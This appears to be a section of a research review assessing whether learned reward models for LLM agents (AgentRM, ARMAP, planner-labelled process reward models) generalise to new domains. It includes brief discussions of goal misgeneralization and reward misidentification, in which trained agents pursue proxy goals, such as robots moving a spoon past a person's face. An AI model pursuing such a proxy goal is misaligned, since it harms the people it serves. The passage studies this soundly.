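In this table, greedy decoding means one attempt in which the agent always picks the most likely next token. The other columns show Best-of-5 results, and higher is better.

| Held-out task | Test cases | Greedy | Explicit model | Implicit model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in simulated rooms) | 112 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
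| Jericho (text adventures) | 20 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| PDDL (planning games) | 60 | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up weather, films and research) | 60 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| ToolOperation (to-do lists and spreadsheets) | 40 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| Unweighted mean | | 47.0 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 49.8 |

The means in the last row are calculated from the published scores. Xia and colleagues report overall averages of 61.5 for the explicit model, 54.7 for the implicit model, 52.7 for greedy decoding and 52.1 for the judge. Those averages give more weight to tasks with more test cases and include the three training tasks, which account for 424 of the 741 cases.

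The choice of average matters most for the judge. On the held-out tasks, the judge beats greedy decoding by 2.8 points and does about as well as the implicit model. Its overall score is slightly below greedy decoding, mainly because of ScienceWorld, where it gets 29.3 and greedy decoding gets 48.5. The researchers conclude from the overall score that an 8B model can't guide an agent effectively without reward training.

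The explicit model's gain is also uneven. BabyAI and Maze account for about 80% of it, and the other four tasks improve by an average of 2.9 points. BabyAI resembles two of the training tasks. Maze looks less like them, but it has only 25 test cases, so its 28-point gain is a difference of seven mazes.

Step-level beam search with the same reward model raises the overall average to 63.3. On the held-out tasks it averages 55.6, slightly less than Best-of-5, although it raises the PDDL score to 41.4.

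### Is greedy decoding the right baseline?

A reward model's contribution is the difference in performance between the attempt it chooses and one chosen at random from the same set. Xia and colleagues don't report results for a random choice. Greedy decoding is a poor substitute because producing five different attempts requires some randomness, which can make the average attempt better or worse than the greedy one.

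Sampling several attempts probably helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In Maze, even the untrained judge reaches 72, 20 points above greedy decoding, so the sampled attempts may be better there. In PDDL, all three selectors do worse than greedy decoding, which suggests that the sampled attempts are worse. The explicit model's fall from 37.7 to 33.3 therefore doesn't prove that it chooses badly, and it still beats the judge by more than 10 points.

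Comparing the two selectors avoids this problem if they chose from the same attempts. The explicit model beats the judge on five of the six held-out tasks, loses by one point on ToolQuery, and leads by 6.9 points on average. This lead is better evidence for transfer than the 9.7-point gain over greedy decoding, because both selectors use an 8B Llama model and differ mainly in reward training. But the judge also has to compare five long runs in a single prompt, which may put it at a disadvantage.

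Another test avoids that disadvantage. The researchers take pairs of states whose true progress differs by more than 0.3 and check which one each model prefers:

| Held-out task | Judge | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 65.7% | 77.0% |
| Jericho | 46.0% | 64.9% |
| PDDL | 70.7% | 65.4% |
| Maze | 65.8% | 94.7% |
| ToolQuery | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| ToolOperation | 42.1% | 57.9% |

The explicit model averages 72% accuracy and the judge 62%, while guessing would give 50%. The judge is more accurate in PDDL and ToolQuery. Some of these percentages may come from very few pairs. The researchers don't report how many, but the ToolOperation results would fit 8 and 11 correct answers out of 19.

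### Reward models trained on one task

The experiment most like the one in RewardPrediction trains a separate reward model on each of the three tasks and tests it on all three. These are the changes in the agent's Best-of-5 score:

| Training task | WebShop | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+9.0** | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| AlfWorld | −2.1 | **+7.0** | −0.1 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.0 | +4.8 | **+14.4** |

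Outside the training task, three of the six changes are clear gains, two are close to zero and one is a small loss. The average change is +4.1, compared with +10.2 on the training task. Fine-tuning the agent on a single task is far riskier because it lowers the agent's performance on each of the other tasks by 8 to 44 points.

The WebShop result conflicts most sharply with RewardPrediction. Shen and colleagues found that their WebShop model's predictions had virtually no correlation with progress in AlfWorld and only a weak one in ScienceWorld. Here, a model trained on WebShop helps in both, and it helps in ScienceWorld more than the model trained there. Perhaps both models learned general signs of a failing run, such as repeated commands, but this experiment doesn't test that.

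The size of these gains is hard to interpret because Xia and colleagues don't give the starting scores. In their main results, the model trained on all three tasks beats greedy decoding in ScienceWorld by only 1.6 points, or 9.5 with a fine-tuned agent. The gains of 14 and 16 points for single-task models therefore suggest a lower baseline, possibly the score from choices made by a model before its reward training.

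On most of the nine tasks, the reward model trained on all three training tasks works better than those trained on only one. The AlfWorld model is comparatively weak, and the researchers suggest this is because that version of AlfWorld reports only success or failure, which makes its labels less informative.

### More data and stronger agents

A reward model trained on 4,000 states reaches an overall score of 57.6 and achieves more than half of the gain over greedy decoding. The score then rises by about 0.6 points each time the amount of data doubles, up to 61.5. Training the agent on the same amount of data gives worse results.

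AgentRM learned from states that an 8B agent visited, but it also helps agents built on other models. Xia and colleagues emphasise Llama-3-70B, whose overall score rises by 12.6 points, compared with 8.8 for the 8B agent. They describe this as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker agent's experience improves a stronger one. Separating the training tasks from the held-out tasks gives a different picture:

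| Agent's model | Mean gain on the three training tasks | Mean gain on the six held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| AgentGen (a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B) | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.1 | 8.0 |

The larger benefit for the 70B agent comes entirely from the training tasks. AgentRM still helps the 70B agent on held-out tasks, but slightly less than it helps the 8B agent, although the 70B agent has less room to improve because it starts at 60.2.

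When AgentRM chooses among attempts sampled from Qwen2.5-14B, the ToolQuery score falls from 80.0 to 48.3. This drop explains the small average gain, since the other five held-out tasks improve by 9.4 points on average. It is too large to ignore for developers who plan to use AgentRM with an unfamiliar agent. Without a comparison to picking an attempt at random, it isn't clear whether AgentRM chose badly or the sampled attempts were poor.

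Results on PDDL, the only held-out task where the 8B agent got worse, improve with both of the larger agents and with AgentGen. As the number of attempts per PDDL task grows from 8 to 128, the explicit model's results keep improving, while the implicit model's eventually get worse. The judge's results improve little, partly because the attempts no longer fit in its prompt.

AgentRM works best on the tasks it was trained on, when paired with an agent fine-tuned for those tasks. In that setting, best-of-5 sampling raises the score from 61.4 to 71.0 in WebShop, from 71.6 to 94.8 in AlfWorld and from 66.6 to 76.1 in ScienceWorld.

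On mathematics and programming problems, AgentRM makes almost no difference. Scores change from 81.1 to 79.1 on one benchmark, from 48.4 to 49.2 on another and from 13.3 to 13.9 on a third. A good selector should raise scores when it has five attempts to choose from, so a simple reading is that AgentRM's training didn't transfer to these problems. The researchers instead take the results to mean that it learned general reasoning skills.

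### Reworded commands

An agent that has memorised AlfWorld's commands may fail when their wording changes. Xia and colleagues make four small changes:

- "Clean", "cool" and "heat" commands use the word "using" in place of "with".
- "Go to" becomes "move to".
- "Take the object from the container" becomes "from the container take the object".
- The space between an object's name and its number disappears.

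With AgentRM, the agent succeeds in 54.5% of tasks under the original wording and in 48.5% to 54.5% when the wording is changed. Two agents fine-tuned on AlfWorld lose more. AgentGym falls from 61.9% to as low as 29.1%, and Agent-FLAN falls from 67.2% to as low as 21.6%.

This comparison tests the agents more than the reward model, because AgentRM guides an agent that was never fine-tuned on AlfWorld and so had no commands to memorise. Isolating the reward model's robustness would require reporting the same agent's results without AgentRM under each wording.

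They list a fifth change, removing all AlfWorld data and retraining, which would be much more informative because it would test a reward model trained on WebShop and ScienceWorld on AlfWorld. But the reported success rate and progress score, 54.5 and 67.7, are identical to the original model's. Retraining on different data would be unlikely to reproduce both numbers exactly, so the researchers may have copied the original results because the agent had no AlfWorld training to remove.

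### Are the actions enough?

AgentRM's input contains the agent's written thoughts, its actions and the observations, except for the observation that follows the latest action. AgentRM therefore has to judge an action before its result is known. To find out which parts matter, Xia and colleagues retrain the model with different inputs:

| Input | Published overall score | Mean of the six held-out tasks |
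|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5 | 56.7 |
| With the latest observation added | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Without observations | 61.2 | 56.8 |
| Without thoughts | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| Without thoughts or observations | 58.3 | 47.2 |
| Greedy decoding, no reward model | 52.7 | 47.0 |

They conclude that the model relies mainly on actions and that a developer could leave out everything else to save computing time, but the results on the held-out tasks don't support this advice. With actions alone, the mean on those tasks falls to 47.2, which removes almost all of the gain over greedy decoding. On the training tasks, the same change lowers the mean by only 2.0 points.

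Much of the fall comes from Maze, which drops from 80 to 44. Even without Maze, the gain on held-out tasks shrinks from 6.0 points to 1.8. Actions may be enough where the model has already learned their usual effects. In a new environment, the model seems to need either the agent's thoughts or the observations to infer what is happening.

### Training tasks written after the fact

AgentRM still depends on environments that score the end of each run. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, avoid this requirement by having a language model write the training data. (This is a different group from the one behind VLWM-critic.)

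1. Llama-3-70B looks at an environment and proposes a task.
2. An agent attempts the task, often unsuccessfully.
3. The language model rewrites the task to fit what the agent actually did, so the run becomes a success.
4. The model produces a second run that doesn't fulfil the rewritten task.

In one ScienceWorld pair, the task is to focus on a jug in the greenhouse and then move it to a box. The agent goes to the greenhouse and focuses on the jug in the good run, but tries to connect a painting to the kitchen in the bad one. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model learns to score the good run higher, using the same ranking loss as the models in RewardPrediction.

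Chen and colleagues train a separate reward model for each environment and don't test one environment's model in another. They do test ScienceWorld on both "seen" and "unseen" tasks. They also report sampled attempts without a reward model, the kind of baseline missing from the AgentRM results:

| Agent | Sampled, seen | Greedy, seen | Best-of-10, seen | Sampled, unseen | Greedy, unseen | Best-of-10, unseen |
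|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 53.9 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B | 24.5 | 29.9 | 35.7 | 20.6 | 23.8 | 28.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 21.1 | 24.5 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| Phi 3.8B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 17.0 |

Choosing with the reward model beats sampling by an average of 7.7 points on seen tasks and 6.9 on unseen ones, so nearly all of the benefit carries over. The gains over greedy decoding are smaller, at 5.0 and 4.6 points. Across ARMAP's main tests, sampling does worse than greedy decoding in 10 of 16 cases and better in four. Comparing AgentRM with greedy decoding may therefore understate its contribution on many tasks and overstate it on a task like Maze.

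However, the unseen tasks are only new examples in a familiar domain. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the official ScienceWorld and AlfWorld test sets as too close to the training tasks, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) classes such tests as in-domain. A language model wrote ARMAP's training tasks, so some of them may resemble the official unseen tasks. Chen and colleagues don't describe checking for this.

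How a reward model is trained affects its performance on unseen tasks, even within one environment. Training it to label each run as good or bad, instead of comparing runs, lowers the Llama 70B agent's score on unseen tasks from 57.0 to 43.3, which is worse than sampling without a reward model. Reducing the training data to a twenty-fifth, about 160 pairs, lowers the score to 47.7.

A prompted Llama-3-70B can also score runs without any reward training. With this judge, the Phi agent scores 16.0 on seen ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 20.0 with the trained 3B model and 10.0 with sampling. In this setting, a small amount of in-domain training helped more than using a model about 20 times larger, but the prompted judge still achieved over half of the trained model's gain over sampling.

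### Step labels from a planner

For transfer between planning domains, the best evidence comes from Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*. They use 11 domains written in PDDL, including two versions of BlocksWorld, a sliding-tile puzzle and several delivery problems. A classical planner finds the shortest solution from each state, so no person or language model has to judge the steps. At each state, their program tries several random actions and labels them by rule:

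| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The action is impossible | picking up a block that has another on top |
| 0.25 | The goal becomes unreachable | leaving a dark task unfinished behind a door that can't be used again |
| 0.5 | The agent will have to return to an earlier state | putting a block back where it came from |
| 0.75 | The action is valid but not part of a shortest solution | taking a longer route |
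| 1 | The action belongs to a shortest solution | lifting the block that has to move first |

The program then takes the best action and repeats until it reaches the goal. It turns each action into an English sentence with a template. This produces about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems.

The planner's labels rate each action, not closeness to the goal. Every step of a perfect BlocksWorld solution gets a 1, while the labels in RewardPrediction rise gradually. A model could therefore learn to predict the planner's labels perfectly without being able to estimate how far a good run has progressed.

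Pisano and Navigli train reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mathematics dataset, either alone or with an equal amount of planning data. They leave one planning domain, Rooms, out of the training data. In Rooms, an agent must turn off the lights in a set of rooms, and each door breaks after one use. Each reward model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

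| Model and mathematics data | Ten training domains, without planning data | Ten training domains, with it | Rooms, without planning data | Rooms, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 54.6 | 90.8 | 25.7 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 50.2 | 94.5 | 63.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 2.9 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (already a reward model) | 44.0 | 92.1 | 17.3 | 90.3 |

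With planning data, the models average 91.7 on new problems from the ten training domains and 84.9 in Rooms, a small drop for a domain they were not trained on. RewardPrediction does not include this kind of test.

Rooms may be an easy domain to transfer to. In VisitGrid, one of the training domains, an agent also has to move around and visit a set of places, and the same program writes the sentences and labels for both domains. Many of the wrong steps are impossible actions, which a model can catch by checking the domain's rules, without estimating progress. With only one held-out domain, we also can't tell how much the result depends on the choice of domain.

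Adding planning data also helps outside planning. On MR-Ben, a benchmark of reasoning errors, the four models' average scores outside mathematics rise by 3.6 to 13.8 points. On the mathematical errors in ProcessBench, three of them improve by 2.3, 2.4 and 13.6 points, and the existing reward model barely changes. But the models with planning data also had twice as much training data, and measuring how much of the gain comes from planning would require a control with the same amount of extra non-planning data. On mathematics, a model trained only on planning data does worse than the models trained on mathematics.

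### Other reward models from 2026

*MemReward* (2026) links each new question to similar ones in a graph and uses a trained network to predict whether an answer deserves a reward. The researchers trained the network on ten benchmarks and held out three others, on mathematics and common sense. Language models trained with the predicted rewards came within 0.23 and 0.75 points of models trained with the true labels. But the benchmarks consist of single questions with answers, not environments in which an agent acts and observes the results.

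*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) combines written criticism with a numerical reward, and the resulting agent scores 43.7% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. This score measures the complete agent, so it isn't direct evidence that the reward model is accurate in an unseen environment.

### How these tests differ from RewardPrediction

| | RewardPrediction's trained models | AgentRM | ARMAP | Pisano and Navigli |
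|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | progress through an expert run, used to rank pairs | expected final result, from tree search | whether a run fits its task, used to rank pairs | quality of each action, from a planner |
| Backbone | 1.5 billion parameters | 8 billion | 3 billion | 7 or 8 billion |
| Training domains | one, or all five | three, or one | one | ten, plus mathematics |
| Held out | the other four domains | six tasks | new tasks in the same domain | one planning domain |
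| Test | correlation with progress | choosing among five attempts | choosing among ten attempts, or guiding a search | finding the first wrong step |

AgentRM's WebShop model helped in two other domains without being trained on them, so the number of training domains can't be the only reason that AgentRM transfers better than the model in RewardPrediction. AgentRM also has a backbone more than five times as large, and its labels come from an agent's own successes and mistakes instead of expert and random runs. These differences occur together, so the published results don't show how much each one contributes.

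The tests also have different requirements. To choose among five attempts, a reward model only has to rank runs of the same task by the same agent, so the uneven spacing between rewards that EPIC distance penalises doesn't affect the choice.

Even a weak correlation can help in choosing among an agent's attempts. Shen and colleagues' single-domain models have an average correlation of roughly 0.27 with progress in new domains. Suppose a reward model's scores had the same correlation with success, and its agent succeeded in half of its attempts. If the scores for successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, the model would score a success above a failure about 65% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of five independent attempts would then raise the success rate from 50% to about 66%, a larger gain than AgentRM's on held-out tasks.

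That estimate probably overstates how well the models in RewardPrediction perform. Part of their correlation may come from distinguishing an expert from an agent that acts at random. Five attempts by the same agent are harder to distinguish because they look much more alike.

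## Why do learned reward models fail in new domains?

Shen and colleagues think reward models fail in new domains because they overfit, learning surface patterns of the training domain instead of a general idea of progress. This is plausible, but their only evidence is the rise in error, which could also result from a small backbone, narrow training data or a misleading pattern in the labels. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Paraphrasing the training text might reduce reliance on memorised phrases, but it wouldn't help if the backbone lacked knowledge about shops.

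### A proxy that works until the domain changes

The general idea behind this kind of failure comes from research on video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that awards 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles.

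Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent simply gets stuck or dies.

In the training levels, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor either goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the real goal or is rewarded more often. In another of their games, an agent rewarded only for opening chests learned to value keys and kept collecting them even when it had more than it needed.

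Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. In a maze game, however, the agent kept relying on location until the reward's position varied over quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also found goal misgeneralization in agents trained on randomised environments. Methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one, were more robust.

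Langosco and colleagues' agents learned the wrong goal even though they received the correct reward throughout training. A learned reward model can add an earlier error. If the model has learned a proxy for the intended goal, even an agent that follows it perfectly will pursue the wrong goal. Better planning may then make the outcome worse because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, an agent that predicts its environment more accurately can pursue a biased reward more competently.

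In CoinRun, the agent had a separate critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. This is especially close to reward modelling because it is much the same job as predicting an expected outcome. The critic also learned a proxy, but a different one from the proxy that guided the agent's actions.

### Memorised wording

A reward model that has memorised which of AlfWorld's stock phrases go with high labels has no basis for predicting rewards in a web shop, where those phrases never appear.

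Reward models can be sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (2025) tests models that rate chatbot answers by altering their inputs in ways that preserve the meaning of a text or the correct ranking. The best models became much less accurate, and in many cases did worse than random guessing. Training a model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase made it more robust, even to other kinds of change.

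The evidence for agents is less direct. AgentRM lost nearly all its benefit on held-out tasks when it saw only an agent's actions, perhaps because it couldn't interpret unfamiliar commands. In RewardPrediction, the model trained on AlfWorld works in TextWorld, which may be partly due to similar phrasing, but the model trained on TextWorld barely works in AlfWorld.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, studied how wording affects a model that writes complete plans instead of scoring them. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, about the size of Shen and colleagues' backbone, using 40,000 solved PDDL problems from ten planning domains, with a fifth set aside for validation. A program called VAL checked that every action was possible and that the plan reached the goal. The model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those ten domains, but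 for none of the 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

The researchers then made three changes:

- **Anonymised symbols.** They replaced the names of actions, objects and facts with codes such as "a_0" and "o_7", using different codes for every problem.
- **Compact plans.** They removed step numbers, brackets and the end marker, so that a step became "move truck1 depot1 depot2".
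- **Verifier rewards.** After one pass of ordinary training on compact plans, they switched to reinforcement learning. A plan earned 1 if it reached the goal and 0.1 if it was valid but fell short. It lost 0.1 if an action was impossible.

The figures are percentages of valid plans:

| Version | Ten training domains | BlocksWorld | Maintenance | Satellite | Parking | Rover and Briefcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
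| Standard | 82.9 | 90 | 98 | 16 | 56 | 0 |
| Anonymised symbols | 71.4 | 100 | 0 | 13 | 45 | 0 |
| Compact plans | 72.2 | 4 | 99 | 16 | 62 | 0 |
| Compact plans with verifier rewards | 78.1 | 92 | 98 | 34 | 14 | 0 |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the planner depends heavily on surface form. However, most of the drop from each change in form comes from a single domain. Without Maintenance, anonymising the symbols lowers the average only from 81.2 to 79.3. Without BlocksWorld, using compact plans lowers it from 82.1 to 79.8. The standard model's BlocksWorld score went from 96 to 50 to 90 over three passes through the data, so unstable training may explain part of the collapse in that domain. Each version was trained only once.

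The design also doesn't test whether the standard model had memorised names, which would require changing the names only at test time. The researchers retrained the model for each format and tested it in that format, so the drops show that some formats are harder to learn from. If anything, the zero for anonymised symbols is evidence against wording as the main obstacle, because that model had no familiar names to rely on and still didn't transfer.

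These results bear only indirectly on reward models. One impossible action invalidates a whole plan, so a planner can score 0% despite considerable partial ability, whereas a reward model's estimates can count as partly right. Still, in Rover and Briefcase the planner wrote correct syntax and rarely attempted an impossible action, yet it went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It had learned something general about which actions are possible but not about which are useful, which is what a reward model has to estimate.

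This may explain why Pisano and Navigli's reward models did so well in a new planning domain, where many of the errors were impossible actions.

### Recognising an expert

All the failed runs in RewardPrediction come from random commands, so any feature that distinguishes purposeful from random behaviour predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to the goal.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied a similar set-up with simulated robots. They added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions, so that some runs were skilful and others clumsy, and trained a reward model on about 52,000 comparisons between runs. Then they trained robots to maximise the learned reward:

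| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model therefore rewarded moving it further in that direction, and the robot moved the spoon past the person's face and behind the head. The learned rewards also gave these failing robots higher scores than robots trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the rewards rather than from how the robots learned from them. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the robot's performance but only slightly raised the reward model's test accuracy.

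*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests models trained on text with a misleading cue. The model is given five foods, four from one category and one from another, and has to pick the odd one out. If the four matching foods are always fruit during training, the rule "choose whatever isn't fruit" works perfectly. When the matching foods came from a different category, models trained this way often scored about 20%, the same as guessing. A method that also used unlabelled examples from the new category learned the intended rule.

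So reward models do learn cues like this. But recognising experts can't by itself explain the failures in RewardPrediction, because a general sign of purposeful behaviour, such as not opening the same cabinet twice, should also work in other domains. If the benchmark pools the two runs of each pair, a model that only distinguished experts from random agents would have an error of about 0.34. The single-domain models average 0.600 in new domains, so if they recognise experts at all, they must rely mostly on signs specific to the training domain. Wording is an obvious candidate.

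### Counting steps

The labels in an expert run rise with every step, so when a training pair contains two excerpts from the same run, the longer one almost always has the higher label. A reward model can therefore rank these pairs correctly by text length alone. The few random steps added to each expert run weaken the link between length and label only slightly.

The models must have learned more than how to count steps. A model that only counted steps would do about as well as the monotonic baseline, at 0.540. Every single-domain model does better than that in its own domain, though their average in other domains is worse.

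A model that both counts steps and recognises expert runs is more worrying. It could score the random potato run 0 throughout and raise its score by a fixed amount at every step of the expert run. Its scores would match the labels almost perfectly, even if it never read the goal. Low error in the training domain is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the goal, even in that domain.

A test used on models that score written maths solutions could help to check this. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, suspected that these models might only be recognising the final answer. They replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions. The models became much less accurate, so they must have been using the earlier steps. The equivalent test for an agent would be to replace the middle of the potato run with an equally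 long stretch of some other task. If the reward model counts steps, its score would hardly change.

### Too few training domains

Most research on the number of training domains concerns step-level reward models for mathematics, which judge each step of a written solution. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such models on college-level questions in 14 subjects. They generated 16 answers per question and compared an unweighted majority vote with one weighted by the reward model's scores. Weighting by the best mathematics model's scores raised accuracy by 4.80 points in mathematics but by only 0.71 across the other subjects. The gain was 2.00 points in chemistry and 0.20 in history.

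The researchers then trained reward models on solutions from all 14 subjects. As a control, they compared two training sets of the same size and question format, one containing only mathematics and the other a mixture of subjects. The model trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics too. The gain from variety therefore can't come only from learning the question format or having more data. But the mixture covered the same subjects as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would do in a subject it wasn't trained on.

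Lee and colleagues used the same 14 subjects. They compared models trained and tested on a single subject with models trained on all 14. Models that output a score directly, as those in RewardPrediction do, did much worse when trained on one subject, while models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict did only slightly worse. Training on other subjects evidently helps, but the 14-subject models also had far more data, so the improvement could come from the variety of subjects, the amount of data, or both.

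Other experiments suggest that a reward model trained on a single domain can transfer better if it is trained differently. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a model to judge whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones, instead of whether it is correct, and reports strong transfer from one subject to others. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trains on artificial symbolic problems and tests on mathematics. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, rose from 4.1 without this training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The final score is still poor, but the improvement did not require adding any new domains.

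Training on a particular number of domains doesn't guarantee that a model will work in new ones. Pisano and Navigli's reward models did well in a new domain after training on ten, but Belcamino and colleagues' planner, also trained on ten, produced no valid plans in two new domains.

### Which domain to train on

Some training domains may be better than others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, by researchers at Meta and three universities, trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent with reinforcement learning in one environment and tests it in three others. Three of the four environments are also in RewardPrediction, and the fourth is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. In the main comparison, the agent learned from example runs in every environment except Sokoban before reinforcement learning.

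The last two columns give changes in success rate, in percentage points. The final one averages the published results for the other three environments:

| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average steps per run | Change at home | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
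| AlfWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training the agent in one environment made it worse in all the others, so the better training environments are those that reduced its performance less. The researchers attribute the differences to how much information each observation contains and how hard planning is. They estimate planning difficulty from the length of runs, counting every failure as 50 steps.

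Training on AlfWorld lowered the agent's success rate in ScienceWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%. Training on Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0%, even though Sokoban's text is much less similar to ScienceWorld's.

Four environments are too few to establish two causes, and the researchers call this evidence indicative. The loss in other environments also depends on how much the agent improves in the one it trains on. When the researchers trained it longer on ScienceWorld, its gain there doubled to 41.8 points and its average loss elsewhere grew from 2.2 to 4.0. But the size of the gain doesn't fully explain the loss. With longer training on Sokoban, the agent gained 68.4 points there, more than it had gained in AlfWorld, and lost only 4.7 elsewhere.

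The researchers tested the first of their two causes by adding irrelevant text to half of the training runs. An AlfWorld observation might mention that the wall is blue, or that a monitor shows a shopping page. Success rates in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons. For example, an agent trained on WebShop improved from 17.0% to 25.8% in AlfWorld, above the 21.9% it had before reinforcement learning in WebShop. By the paper's own formula, the percentage gains for agents without the example runs should be about 20% to 30%, not the published 33% to 43%.

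Two other choices affected how much the agent lost:

- **Thinking before acting.** Turning off written reasoning, in both training and testing, lowered success in other environments in 13 of 17 published comparisons. An agent trained on AlfWorld fell from 30.5% to 1.0% in WebShop, while its success rate in AlfWorld itself fell by only about 9 points.
- **Learning from example runs first.** This protected the environments that the examples covered. After training on Sokoban, an agent without the examples fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in WebShop, while an agent with them fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But the examples didn't cover Sokoban. After training on AlfWorld, the agent with the examples fell from 14.1% to 9.8% in Sokoban, while the agent without them rose slightly, from 12.5% to 14.0%.

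The ranking of environments in these agent results doesn't carry over to reward models. AlfWorld was the worst training environment for agents, but in RewardPrediction the AlfWorld model has the lowest average error in new domains. The WebShop model has the highest, even though WebShop's product pages contain a lot of text. The benefit of written reasoning carries over better, since Lee and colleagues' reasoning models also depended less on varied training. Researchers could test whether irrelevant sentences also help reward models by adding them to the training runs without changing the labels.

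### Too small a backbone

A small backbone has less general knowledge, so it may rely more on patterns in its training data. But larger backbones haven't reliably improved transfer in step-level reward models.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compares models trained step by step only in mathematics with models that judge final results. At 9 billion parameters, the step-level model was better on programming problems and worse on graduate-level science questions. At 32 billion, it was worse on the programming problems and better on the science questions.

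Lee and colleagues tested reward models on solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer. When they increased the backbone from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, models that judge the whole solution improved, but models that judge each step got worse. They suggest that this is because step-level training treats everything after the first error as wrong, and a larger model follows that rule more closely. In general, a larger backbone may learn a false rule in the training data better than a smaller one does.

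A backbone's prior knowledge may matter more than its size. Zeng and colleagues trained a backbone specialised in mathematics and a general Llama model on all 14 subjects, and the mathematics model performed worse. They attributed this to its limited general knowledge.

None of these experiments involves an agent acting in an environment. The direct test would be to train a larger backbone on the same 35,000 pairs from one domain and see whether its error falls in the other four.

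### Telling the explanations apart

Changing the domain changes everything at once, so the best place to look for a misleading cue is the domain where the model works. The AlfWorld model has an error of 0.212 there. Researchers could edit the potato run in one respect at a time and see how the scores respond:

| Change to the run | Correct scores | A model that relies on wording | A model that recognises experts | A model that counts steps |
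|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword every command and observation | stay the same | become erratic | stay about the same | stay the same |
| Change the goal to "put a clean mug in cabinet" | stay near 0 | may still rise | still rise | still rise |
| Open ten empty cabinets before finding the potato | stay low, then rise | stay low until a familiar phrase appears | fall during the detour | rise during the detour |

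The second row matters most for Shen and colleagues' claim, because a model with a general measure of progress must detect a changed goal. The first row would show whether wording causes the failure. If the error stays near 0.212 after every sentence has changed, memorised phrases can't be the main problem.

These tests need only edited text and the existing models. Testing the effect of the number of domains would require training two new models on 35,000 pairs each. We would train one on pairs from a single domain and the other on 8,750 pairs from each of four domains, then test both on the fifth domain. If the second model did clearly better, variety would be the reason, since both models would have the same amount of data.

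## How reliable are language models as judges of plans in other tests?

Prompted judges did fairly well on RewardPrediction, where every failed run consists of random commands. In other tests, where failures look much more like successes, recent reasoning models can usually tell whether a short formal plan works. But when two tool-using agents have both made a reasonable attempt at a task, even the best judges pick the better attempt only about 70% of the time.

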